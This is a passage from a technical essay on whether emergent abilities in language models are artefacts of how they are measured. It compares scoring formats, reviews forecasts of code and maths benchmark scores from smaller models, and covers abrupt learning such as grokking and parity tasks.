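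Du and colleagues also apply the argument to the LaMDA tasks whose curves Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had smoothed by using the Brier score. The four tasks have two, two, four and five options. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, in which case giving every option equal probability would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16. Only the largest model beat those values. If they are right, much of the smooth curve may reflect models becoming less confident in bad guesses. But they inferred the division from how low the published scores were, so this conclusion is less certain than the four-option arithmetic.

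### The wrong answers matter too

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason why continuous scores can fail. Schaeffer and two of his coauthors also wrote the 2023 paper. The 2024 paper follows individual exam questions through each step of calculating accuracy.

The tester converts the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is minus the loss, to a probability. Dividing this by the total probability of all the options gives the right answer's share. Accuracy is 1 if this share is the largest and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented question put to three models of increasing size.

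| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −4.6 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Probability of the right answer | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.4% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Right answer's share among the four options | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

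The log-likelihood rises steadily, but the share falls and recovers, because the medium model has become much more attracted to one wrong answer.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how often this happens in five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and the compute used to train the model. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total for the available options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, but converting it to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

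Most of the damage therefore happens before any answer is marked right or wrong. The division brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers, which can't be calculated from the probability of the right one. The division is therefore a substitution, and only the last step, converting the result to accuracy, is a coarsening. A Brier score avoids the coarsening but still depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

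The log-likelihood of the correct answer tends to improve smoothly, but it can improve for reasons unrelated to knowing the answer. Suppose an untrained model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.01%, and later learns that a letter comes next and gives each 25%. The loss on the correct letter falls from 9.2 to 1.4 nats, although the model is still guessing. Du and colleagues raise this objection to work by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, who measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the right options and found smooth improvement on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Perplexity on the wrong options was also falling, and the two diverged only at the end of training.

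### Single questions and whole exams

The figures of 90% and 40% describe single questions, whereas most forecasts concern the average over an exam, which can behave very differently. ARC Challenge has 1,172 test questions. If the fluctuations on different questions were independent, they would typically move the average by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, even if no single result were predictable. The averages that Du and colleagues plotted are very regular. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues, the rank correlation between accuracy and training loss was −0.996. Even on MMLU, where the curve has a long flat stretch, it was −0.80.

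Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers do not average out, and in one important respect they are right. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the right answer on every question in a four-option exam. If it spreads the remaining 60% evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% and the model scores 100%. If it puts all 60% on one wrong answer each time, it scores zero. Averaging over more questions reduces random scatter but does not show which case applies. To know that, an analyst would need to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers on each question, and the paper leaves open whether this is possible.

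Predicting which collection of training text will give better results is useful, and it is easier than forecasting the score a larger model will get. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, an experiment in choosing between 25 such collections. Continuous scores based on likelihood made results on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag over 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the target compute.

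Fluctuating wrong answers can make a curve noisy or hard to extrapolate, but they can't by themselves explain why a model stays at 25% on an entire exam and then starts to improve. Something must impair its answers to most of the questions at once, and one possible cause is the way testers ask them.

### Knowing the answer and picking its letter

Testers commonly put multiple-choice questions to a model in one of two formats. In the letter format, the prompt contains the question and all the options, labelled A to D, and the model must produce the right letter. In the completion format, also called cloze, the prompt contains only the question. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, usually corrects for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. A model can have learnt that the Earth's core is mostly iron without having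 learnt to answer with the letter of that option.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared the two formats on MMLU during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model scored above chance early in training in the completion format, but stayed at chance in the letter format until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. The letter score then overtook the completion score, which levelled off. The model therefore had some of the knowledge while its letter score was flat, but the letter format did not detect it.

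Another experiment isolates the skill of picking a letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) told models that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is, and listed four colours. Since the prompt contains the answer, the model only has to find the matching letter. A later version of OLMo 7B went from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, though at some stages in that period it still did poorly on harder exams. The model's ability therefore changed abruptly within a single run. Even so, the gap between its scores for the right letter and for the others kept widening long after accuracy was high.

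Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) make the most direct comparison of metric and format in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. When they kept MMLU's letter format but replaced accuracy, a coarse metric, with the Brier score, a continuous one, the sharp rise remained. Performance rose more smoothly with compute when they kept accuracy and switched to the completion format.

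Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also trained the older models on 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. After this practice, the point at which MMLU scores rose above chance fell from about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of original training to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of 23. A straight line against the logarithm of compute now explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The practice questions may have taught the models some facts, but this extra training was tiny compared with the original training, so it probably taught them mainly how to take the exam.

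This also affects graphs of progress over time. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU in the letter format, but by less than 1 point in the completion format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then converted ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which testers normally score by completion, into letter questions. Newer models, which had almost no advantage on the original versions, led by 12 and 11 points on the converted ones. Developers had probably trained the newer models on more material that resembles exam questions. Someone who tracks MMLU by release date could easily mistake the effect of this training for faster growth in knowledge.

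More recent training runs show the same difference between formats. *IronLLM* (2026) reports two runs in which completion scores rose smoothly, while letter scores fluctuated around 25% early on. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) reports that completion scores improved steadily on an Arabic version of MMLU, and describes that format as more reliable for tracking progress during training.

### Why completion is not the true score

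The completion format also has serious limits as a measure of knowledge. It can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and it prevents the model from comparing the answers. Gu and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge in the letter format but only 69.0% by completion. An analyst who followed only the completion curve would see progress slow down just as scores in the letter format approached 100%.

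Which format suits a model also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, averaged the results of 22 models that had seen no solved examples:

| Benchmark | Letter format | Completion format |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Many questions in MMLU and ARC require the model to pick the correct option from several, so it needs to see them together. In HellaSwag, the task is to continue a text, which is what language models are trained to predict. Giving the models solved examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them. Changing the format therefore gives the model a different task.

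Mixing the two formats can create a jump by itself. Gu and colleagues point out that published ARC Challenge scores for Llama 3 8B were 60.2% by completion and 78.6% by letter, and that both kinds of result appeared under the same benchmark name. Testers had generally used completion for older models and letters for newer ones. A graph that combined these two scores would show an 18-point improvement even though the model was the same.

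The OLMES standard tests each model in both formats and keeps the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo model, does the same. This compares weak and strong models fairly, but a graph of the results joins two different measurements, and the curve may bend where the letter score overtakes the completion score.

### What changed at a loss of 2.2?

Using accuracy as the metric did not create the bend on MMLU and C-Eval. But Du and colleagues kept the exam format fixed when they changed the metric, so we can't tell from their results whether, at the threshold, the models were acquiring knowledge or learning to use knowledge they already had. The OLMo results make the second explanation plausible for much of the rise on MMLU.

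Results on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, are a good argument against this explanation. RACE was among the eight datasets on which scores improved from the start, and Du and colleagues say that its prompts resemble those of MMLU, with multiple-choice questions and solved examples. If their models could already pick the right letter on RACE, a lack of that skill can't be what held them back on MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because it requires broad knowledge, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

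The letter explanation does not apply to GSM8K either, because the model writes out its answers as numbers. All four datasets have a threshold near 2.2, perhaps because they depend on a common ability, or perhaps because models overcame several different obstacles at about the same point in training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that practice on maths problems also shifted the rise on GSM8K to smaller amounts of compute. Familiarity with a type of task therefore seems to matter beyond exams with lettered answers.

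The curve can still bend when the test has no answer letters. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-likelihoods of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence. For most grammatical rules, the gap between the two grew during the same part of training in which accuracy rose, while the training loss fell smoothly. Accuracy rose at different times for different rules, so the improvements did not all occur at the same loss.

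For MMLU and C-Eval, a test that needs fairly little compute could distinguish between the explanations, because Du and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training. If those copies score above chance by completion before the loss falls to 2.2, the models gained at least some of the knowledge before the exam technique. If they stay at 25% in both formats, exam technique is a much less likely explanation, and the case for a real threshold in knowledge is considerably stronger.

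## Forecasting code and maths scores from smaller models

The dispute over hindsight suggests testing a smooth metric by applying it to small models and predicting a larger model's score before anyone has measured it. In 2023, Wei called it an open question whether one could forecast a large model's loss from smaller models and then convert that loss to an exact-match score.

Code and maths benchmarks suit this test because their scores can stay near zero and then climb steeply. This can happen because a program must pass all its checks and a maths answer must be exactly right. Guessing also scores almost nothing, whereas on a four-option exam it scores about 25%.

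### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 programming problems in which the model writes a Python function that must pass a set of tests. OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecast before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before the training began.

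The pass rate on a problem is the chance that a single attempt solves it. OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate, averaged the logarithms, and fitted a power law in compute C:

−(average log pass rate) = α/C^k

The constants α and k are positive. This has the same form as the formula for exact-match accuracy on long sums.

A model's average log pass rate doesn't determine its usual HumanEval score, or vice versa. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 0.1%. Its average pass rate is 45%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3%. A model that solves both problems 3% of the time has the same average log but a score of only 3%. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, and the fitted formula alone doesn't give that number. OpenAI reduced the gap between the two measures by sorting problems into six groups based on smaller models' performance,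 since problems within a group have similar pass rates.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It also limited the fit to problems that every model used in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI shows in a graph. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

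This is good evidence that a steep rise can be predicted from much smaller models. But it covers only problems that the small models already solved occasionally. OpenAI also gives a counterexample, a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Measuring a pass rate of 1 in 10,000

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early public attempt at the same kind of forecast. Its method, PassUntil, makes very small pass rates measurable.

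Suppose a model solves each HumanEval problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. If it tries each of the 164 problems once, it will score zero 98% of the time. A model that is ten times better will still score zero 85% of the time, so the usual test rarely distinguishes them. With PassUntil, the tester keeps sampling answers to a problem until r of them have passed, and the score is r divided by the number of attempts. The first success takes an average of 10,000 attempts for the weaker model and 1,000 for the better one.

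To save compute, Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2, which makes the estimates rough. With r = 1, the weaker model has a 5% chance of succeeding within about 500 attempts, and these early successes greatly raise its average score. Over many problems, that average would be about nine times its true pass rate. Waiting for two successes (r = 2) reduces it to about twice the true rate.

PassUntil keeps the original metric and measures it more finely, so it avoids the complaint that partial credit is arbitrary. It doesn't suit multiple-choice exams, where a model can pass a quarter of the time by guessing. Accidental successes also matter when pass rates are so low. On a task about identifying films from emojis, Hu and colleagues removed nine of 50 questions because a model could produce a title such as "It" by chance.

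They trained two series of models, one on code alone and one on a mixture of code and text. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, fitting a curve either to the average over the whole benchmark or to each problem separately.

| Task (training data) | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from each problem |
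|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval (mixture) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding (mixture) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (mixture) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error on HumanEval highlighted in the abstract is the best of these eight results. The worst forecast was 21% too high. The target model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, compared with at least 1,000 times for GPT-4. So the experiment shows that finer measurement reveals a usable trend, but not that the trend holds for models that use far more compute than those in the fit.

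Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to copy an unfamiliar pattern from its prompt, such as writing a date between exclamation marks. On five of them, performance rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes did not succeed once in 100,000 attempts.

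Hu and colleagues suggest that this acceleration occurs because a model may have several ways to solve a task, and a faster-improving one eventually comes to dominate. A curve based on this idea matched their results, but they fitted it afterwards and did not use it to predict anything. The need to get many steps right does not explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula at its own rate, the negative log of the overall success rate is a sum of terms like c/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. The terms that shrink quickly soon become negligible and the slowest remains, so progress falls behind the formula.

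### Through the loss or straight to the score

Wei proposes forecasting in two steps, first predicting loss from compute and then predicting the score from loss. A direct forecast predicts the score from compute without using the loss.

Predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score is useful because loss can improve while the score is still zero. However, an error in the predicted loss can grow in the conversion. Suppose the score follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(10(L − 2))), where L is the loss. A forecaster who predicts a loss of 1.95 when the true value is 2.00 will predict a score of 62% instead of 50%. The same error of 0.05 nats at a loss of 2.5 changes the predicted score by less than half a percentage point. Errors in the loss therefore affect the predicted score most where the curve is steepest.

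In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes on 12 benchmarks. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curves to the smaller runs, and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their direct formula treats the negative log of accuracy as a power law in compute, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing.

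The direct forecasts missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on the maths word problems of GSM8K. On LBPP, another coding benchmark, it was 1.5 points, but scores there were so low that this was 13% of the actual score. A more flexible formula with a bend had a smaller error on LBPP, 0.7 points, but a larger one on GSM8K, 8.1 points.

In a separate comparison, the two-step forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on how they converted loss to accuracy, while the direct formula was off by 1.5. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than the formula with a bend but extrapolated worse, so closeness of fit was a poor guide to which forecast would succeed.

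The logarithm of accuracy is accuracy on a different scale, so these direct forecasts succeeded without a substitute metric. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so their method extends a rise that has already begun and doesn't predict when one will begin. It also depends on the training text. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and maths stayed near chance.

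In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested longer extrapolations on maths. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Compute-based forecasts of the largest model's GSM8K results became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute.

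They also tried a smooth substitute, the likelihood that a model gives to the benchmark's own worked solution. On GSM8K, the relationship between this likelihood and the pass rate became stable using models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target model. On MATH, it became stable only with models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Even on GSM8K, the resulting predictions were about as accurate as those based on compute. To use this relationship, a forecaster would also have to predict the large model's likelihood before that model existed.

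Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average scores 0.01% with one attempt and 63% with 10,000 attempts if one success is enough. With more attempts, the fitted power law became steeper, and its floor disappeared on GSM8K but not on MATH. Forecasting scores for 10,000 attempts required models within a factor of about 30 of the target model's compute, so higher scores did not make the metric easier to predict.

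### Following an expert's solution

Average loss weights every token in a solution equally, although a few tokens may contain most of the reasoning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* therefore uses 80 alternative metrics. The researchers feed a model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. At each token they record, for example, whether the expert's choice is among the model's five most likely, which can be true even when the model can't solve the problem. They also give some tokens more weight than others.

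They tested this on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, a newer OLMo model. From versions saved in the first 80,000 steps, they predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. For each benchmark, they chose the measure that extrapolated best across those early versions. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from compute.

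The new measures gave the most accurate predictions on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy their predictions were off by 4.9 points, while those based on loss were off by 0.1. On OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 points, while those based on compute were almost exactly right. The test also followed one model through training, so it doesn't show whether the method can predict large models' scores from small models.

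On contest maths and programming, the researchers extrapolated the measures but did not forecast the models' accuracy, which someone worried about a sudden rise would want to know. The measures followed smooth curves up to about four times the compute, with errors averaging 3% of their range.

The *DataDecide* experiment on choosing between 25 collections of training text also covered code and maths. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models and checked how often small models correctly predicted which of two collections would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. On the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, predictions based on the small models' accuracy were barely better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Predictions based on the probability the small models gave to correct answers were right about 80% of the time, so a smooth metric on small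 models predicted the larger models' ranking on a coarse one.

On two maths benchmarks, small models' probability scores predicted large models' exact-match accuracy about as well as chance. When Magnusson and colleagues measured probability in the large models too, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that, on the ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the same experiment, its proxy metrics produced over 85% correct rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking by the small models' accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well.

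### Tasks with no usable trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reports much less favourable results. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose in an S-shape.

Details of the set-up could change the result. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer options and in other ways. Loss also involves a choice of metric, because the text used to measure it can change the comparison. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed to give better results at the same loss.

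As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, none of the 46 tasks behind the 39% figure requires a model to write out an answer, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts of code and maths scores. S-shaped curves are also counted as failures, although a forecaster can sometimes predict them once the rise has started. Krajewski and colleagues' errors are unrepresentatively low because they come from popular benchmarks and from models already above chance. Both results could hold if some scores are easy to extrapolate once they start to rise and many others have no stable trend.

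The loss forecast can fail as well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They could not find a reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Some results that seem unpredictable may therefore come from badly tuned small models.

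Later training also makes scores harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that teaching a model to follow instructions can shift its scores substantially without changing its pretraining compute. A forecast based only on that compute would miss any resulting improvement.

### Before the event and after it

OpenAI's forecast is still unusual because the company registered it before the result existed. Most of the other tests are backtests, in which researchers set aside existing large models and try to predict their scores from those of smaller ones. Backtests can expose a bad method, as they did for many two-step forecasts, but researchers can still choose the formula and exclude data that doesn't fit after seeing the results.

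Forecasts of code and maths scores have worked best when the smaller models already succeeded occasionally. If none of them ever succeeds, the forecaster doesn't know what score a given loss will produce. For example, Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 nats on MMLU and GSM8K by testing models on both sides of it. Lourie and colleagues also accept that loss tracks ability when the training data is the same, but add that forecasters often can't predict those abilities in advance.

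Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way around this. They gave models that still scored at or near chance extra training on examples of the task, which made scores start to rise at a higher loss. More examples moved the starting point further. They measured this shift and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which models without the extra training would begin to improve.

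In backtests, this worked using models with about a quarter of the necessary compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on two other benchmarks. A forecast counted as correct if it came within 0.1 nats. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of parameters lowers a loss of 2 by roughly that much, so the tolerance is not small compared with how far ahead the forecasts reached.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Their method forecasts across a fourfold increase in scale, which they describe as far short of OpenAI's factor of 1,000. OpenAI's forecast, however,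 covered problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve.

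## Single training runs: abrupt learning beneath a smooth average

Researchers forecast from smaller models by comparing finished models, but a single model can also improve abruptly during training. In some small experiments, the loss drops as abruptly as the error rate. Switching to a continuous score can't smooth out such a drop, because loss is already continuous. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether anything had been improving before the drop.

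### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as clock hours do at 12. The network had about 400,000 parameters and trained on half of all possible problems, which it answered almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The loss on these unseen problems rose until about step 100,000, then fell. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

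This run shows a long delay more clearly than a sudden change. The improvement looks steep in the published graph because the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the improvement fits into the last factor of ten. On a linear axis, it would stretch over about nine-tenths of the run.

The length of the delay depends on the training setup. On a related task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the problems, cutting that share by one percentage point increased the typical time to generalize by 40% to 50%. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

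### Progress measures inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and began to solve the others after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

They found that the network places numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. For inputs a and b, its score for each candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of five waves of the form

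cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. All five waves peak at the right answer and tend to cancel out elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues then measured two losses at earlier points in training. They computed the restricted loss by keeping only these five waves and a constant in the network's output, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. They computed the excluded loss on the training examples after removing the five waves, which shows how well the network could do by memorization alone.

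During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its examples and the restricted loss stayed high. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss started to fall and the excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000. By then the network had learned the rotation method, and weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, was removing what remained of the memorized solution. Google's PAIR research team describes a similar process on another small task. Most weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other, and the test loss dropped when the last weights attached to irrelevant digits disappeared.

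Nobody could have calculated the restricted or excluded loss at pass 5,000, because both depend on which five frequencies the finished network uses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the model.

Two other measures that Nanda and colleagues tracked require less hindsight. The first is how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are. It rose sharply only during the final clean-up, so it would have given little warning. The second is the sum of the squared weights, which anyone can calculate without understanding the network. It fell smoothly well before the test loss dropped, but an observer wouldn't have known that this meant the network was learning to add. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition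 will happen.

Knowing what to measure only in hindsight is a serious problem for forecasting, but a much smaller one for deciding whether the change was sharp. The rotation method was improving for thousands of passes before the test loss dropped, even though nobody knew at the time how to measure it.

### Learning parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found a progress measure by analysing how training works, without first reverse-engineering a trained network. In their task, a network sees a string of random bits and must say whether the number of ones among a few of them is odd or even, without being told which few. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

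Finding two of the three relevant bits doesn't help the network. If the third bit is random, the answer is too, so the network's best guess is right only half the time and its loss is no better than a coin flip's. A continuous metric can give credit for the correct digits of a long sum, but here partial knowledge doesn't improve the answers.

Most of the networks went through a long plateau in both error and loss, and then improved rapidly. Training doesn't seem to try combinations at random until it finds the right one, because some runs would then succeed very early by luck, and none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues showed that, in many cases, the relevant bits affect the weights slightly differently from the other bits from the beginning. They therefore tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew gradually during the plateau.

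Their mathematical analysis of a simplified network shows why the error drops so late. The network divides the bits into three blocks, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1, and only the three weights on relevant bits change. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since the three stay equal, dw/dt = w² and w = 1/(1 − t). With 100 bits per block, the approximate results are as follows.

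| Time (t) | Weight on each relevant bit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.98 | 50 | about 0% |

The relevant weights have to outweigh 99 irrelevant ones in each block before the answers improve noticeably. The error rate stays above 49% for about 70% of the time it takes to reach zero. With 10,000 bits per block, it stays there for about 97% of the time.

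The weight itself grows faster and faster, so it isn't a steady measure of progress either. But its reciprocal, 1/w, equals 1 − t and falls in a straight line. An analyst who plotted 1/w could predict the end of the plateau from the first half of the run. The right function can be derived from the mathematics of this particular network, but ordinary networks have no such formula.

On the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak groups the parity result with the sums that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, because a softer measure shows gradual progress in both. But edit distance is still a score of the model's answers, whereas the softer measure in the parity case is how far the weights have moved. Before the transition, the parity network's answers were useless by any metric.

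The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two of the wider networks that Barak and colleagues tested, which used a different activation function, the error fell steadily from the start.

### One size, hundreds of runs

Most scaling graphs show only one training run for each model size, but the result of a run also depends on its random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

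At many sizes, the results fell into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers. In the following invented example, a successful run scores 80% and a failed run scores 2%.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Most common score | Average score |
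|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 25% |
| C | 45% | 2% | 37% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 49% |
| E | 90% | 80% | 72% |

A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump of 78 points somewhere, although the chance of success rises gradually with size. The size at which the jump appears depends partly on luck. There is also a 45% chance that at least one model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. The average across runs is smooth, but it includes scores, such as 49%, that no single run gets.

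A run's chance of success can also fall as models grow. On a counting task, average accuracy got worse and then improved as width increased, but the successful runs kept getting better. Wei cites cases where performance worsens before it improves as evidence against metric-based explanations, and some of these could have a similar cause.

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score. They took the largest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged these losses over all the answers. Like exact match, this score depends on the worst digit, but it has no threshold for counting an answer as correct. The addition runs still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out.

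A continuous score can still create clusters, because converting ability into a score changes the spacing between runs. Suppose the runs' ability x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The scores form two clusters even though ability has a single peak. About 23% of runs score below 10%, another 23% score above 90%, and only 11% score between 40% and 60%.

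Loss is less vulnerable to this problem. When x is very low, the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that score, is approximately −x, so it spreads the worst runs out instead of pressing them together near zero. A separate cluster of failures is therefore better evidence of two kinds of outcome when it appears in a loss-based score than when it appears in accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the high-scoring cluster seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, at three layers or at a width of two attention heads (units that combine information from different tokens), well before most runs succeeded. They interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. That may be right, but no depth between two and three layers can be tested. And if one run in 1,000 succeeded at a smaller size, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no successes in 200 runs.

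Fully training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the final layers of existing Qwen2.5 models with random weights and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters. One scored near zero because it didn't produce valid answers, and the other scored 25% or more. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance (25%) or better. The smaller model's runs still formed two clusters when the researchers measured loss on MMLU, but the distribution of their loss on the training text had only one peak.

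These clusters mostly reflect whether a damaged model relearned the exam format, so we can learn little from them about how much knowledge varies between runs. They also don't show how much results would vary if a company trained its largest model from scratch several times.

### How sudden skills can add up to a smooth loss

Averaging over seeds turns jumps into a smooth curve, and averaging over skills can do the same within a single model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and they call these indivisible skills quanta. They also assume that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful, and that each token depends on at most one skill.

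Let the share of tokens that need skill k be

p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1)

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that need it from u to v. A model that has learned the first n skills has a loss of v on the tokens that need those skills and u on the rest, so its average loss is

L = v + (u − v)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

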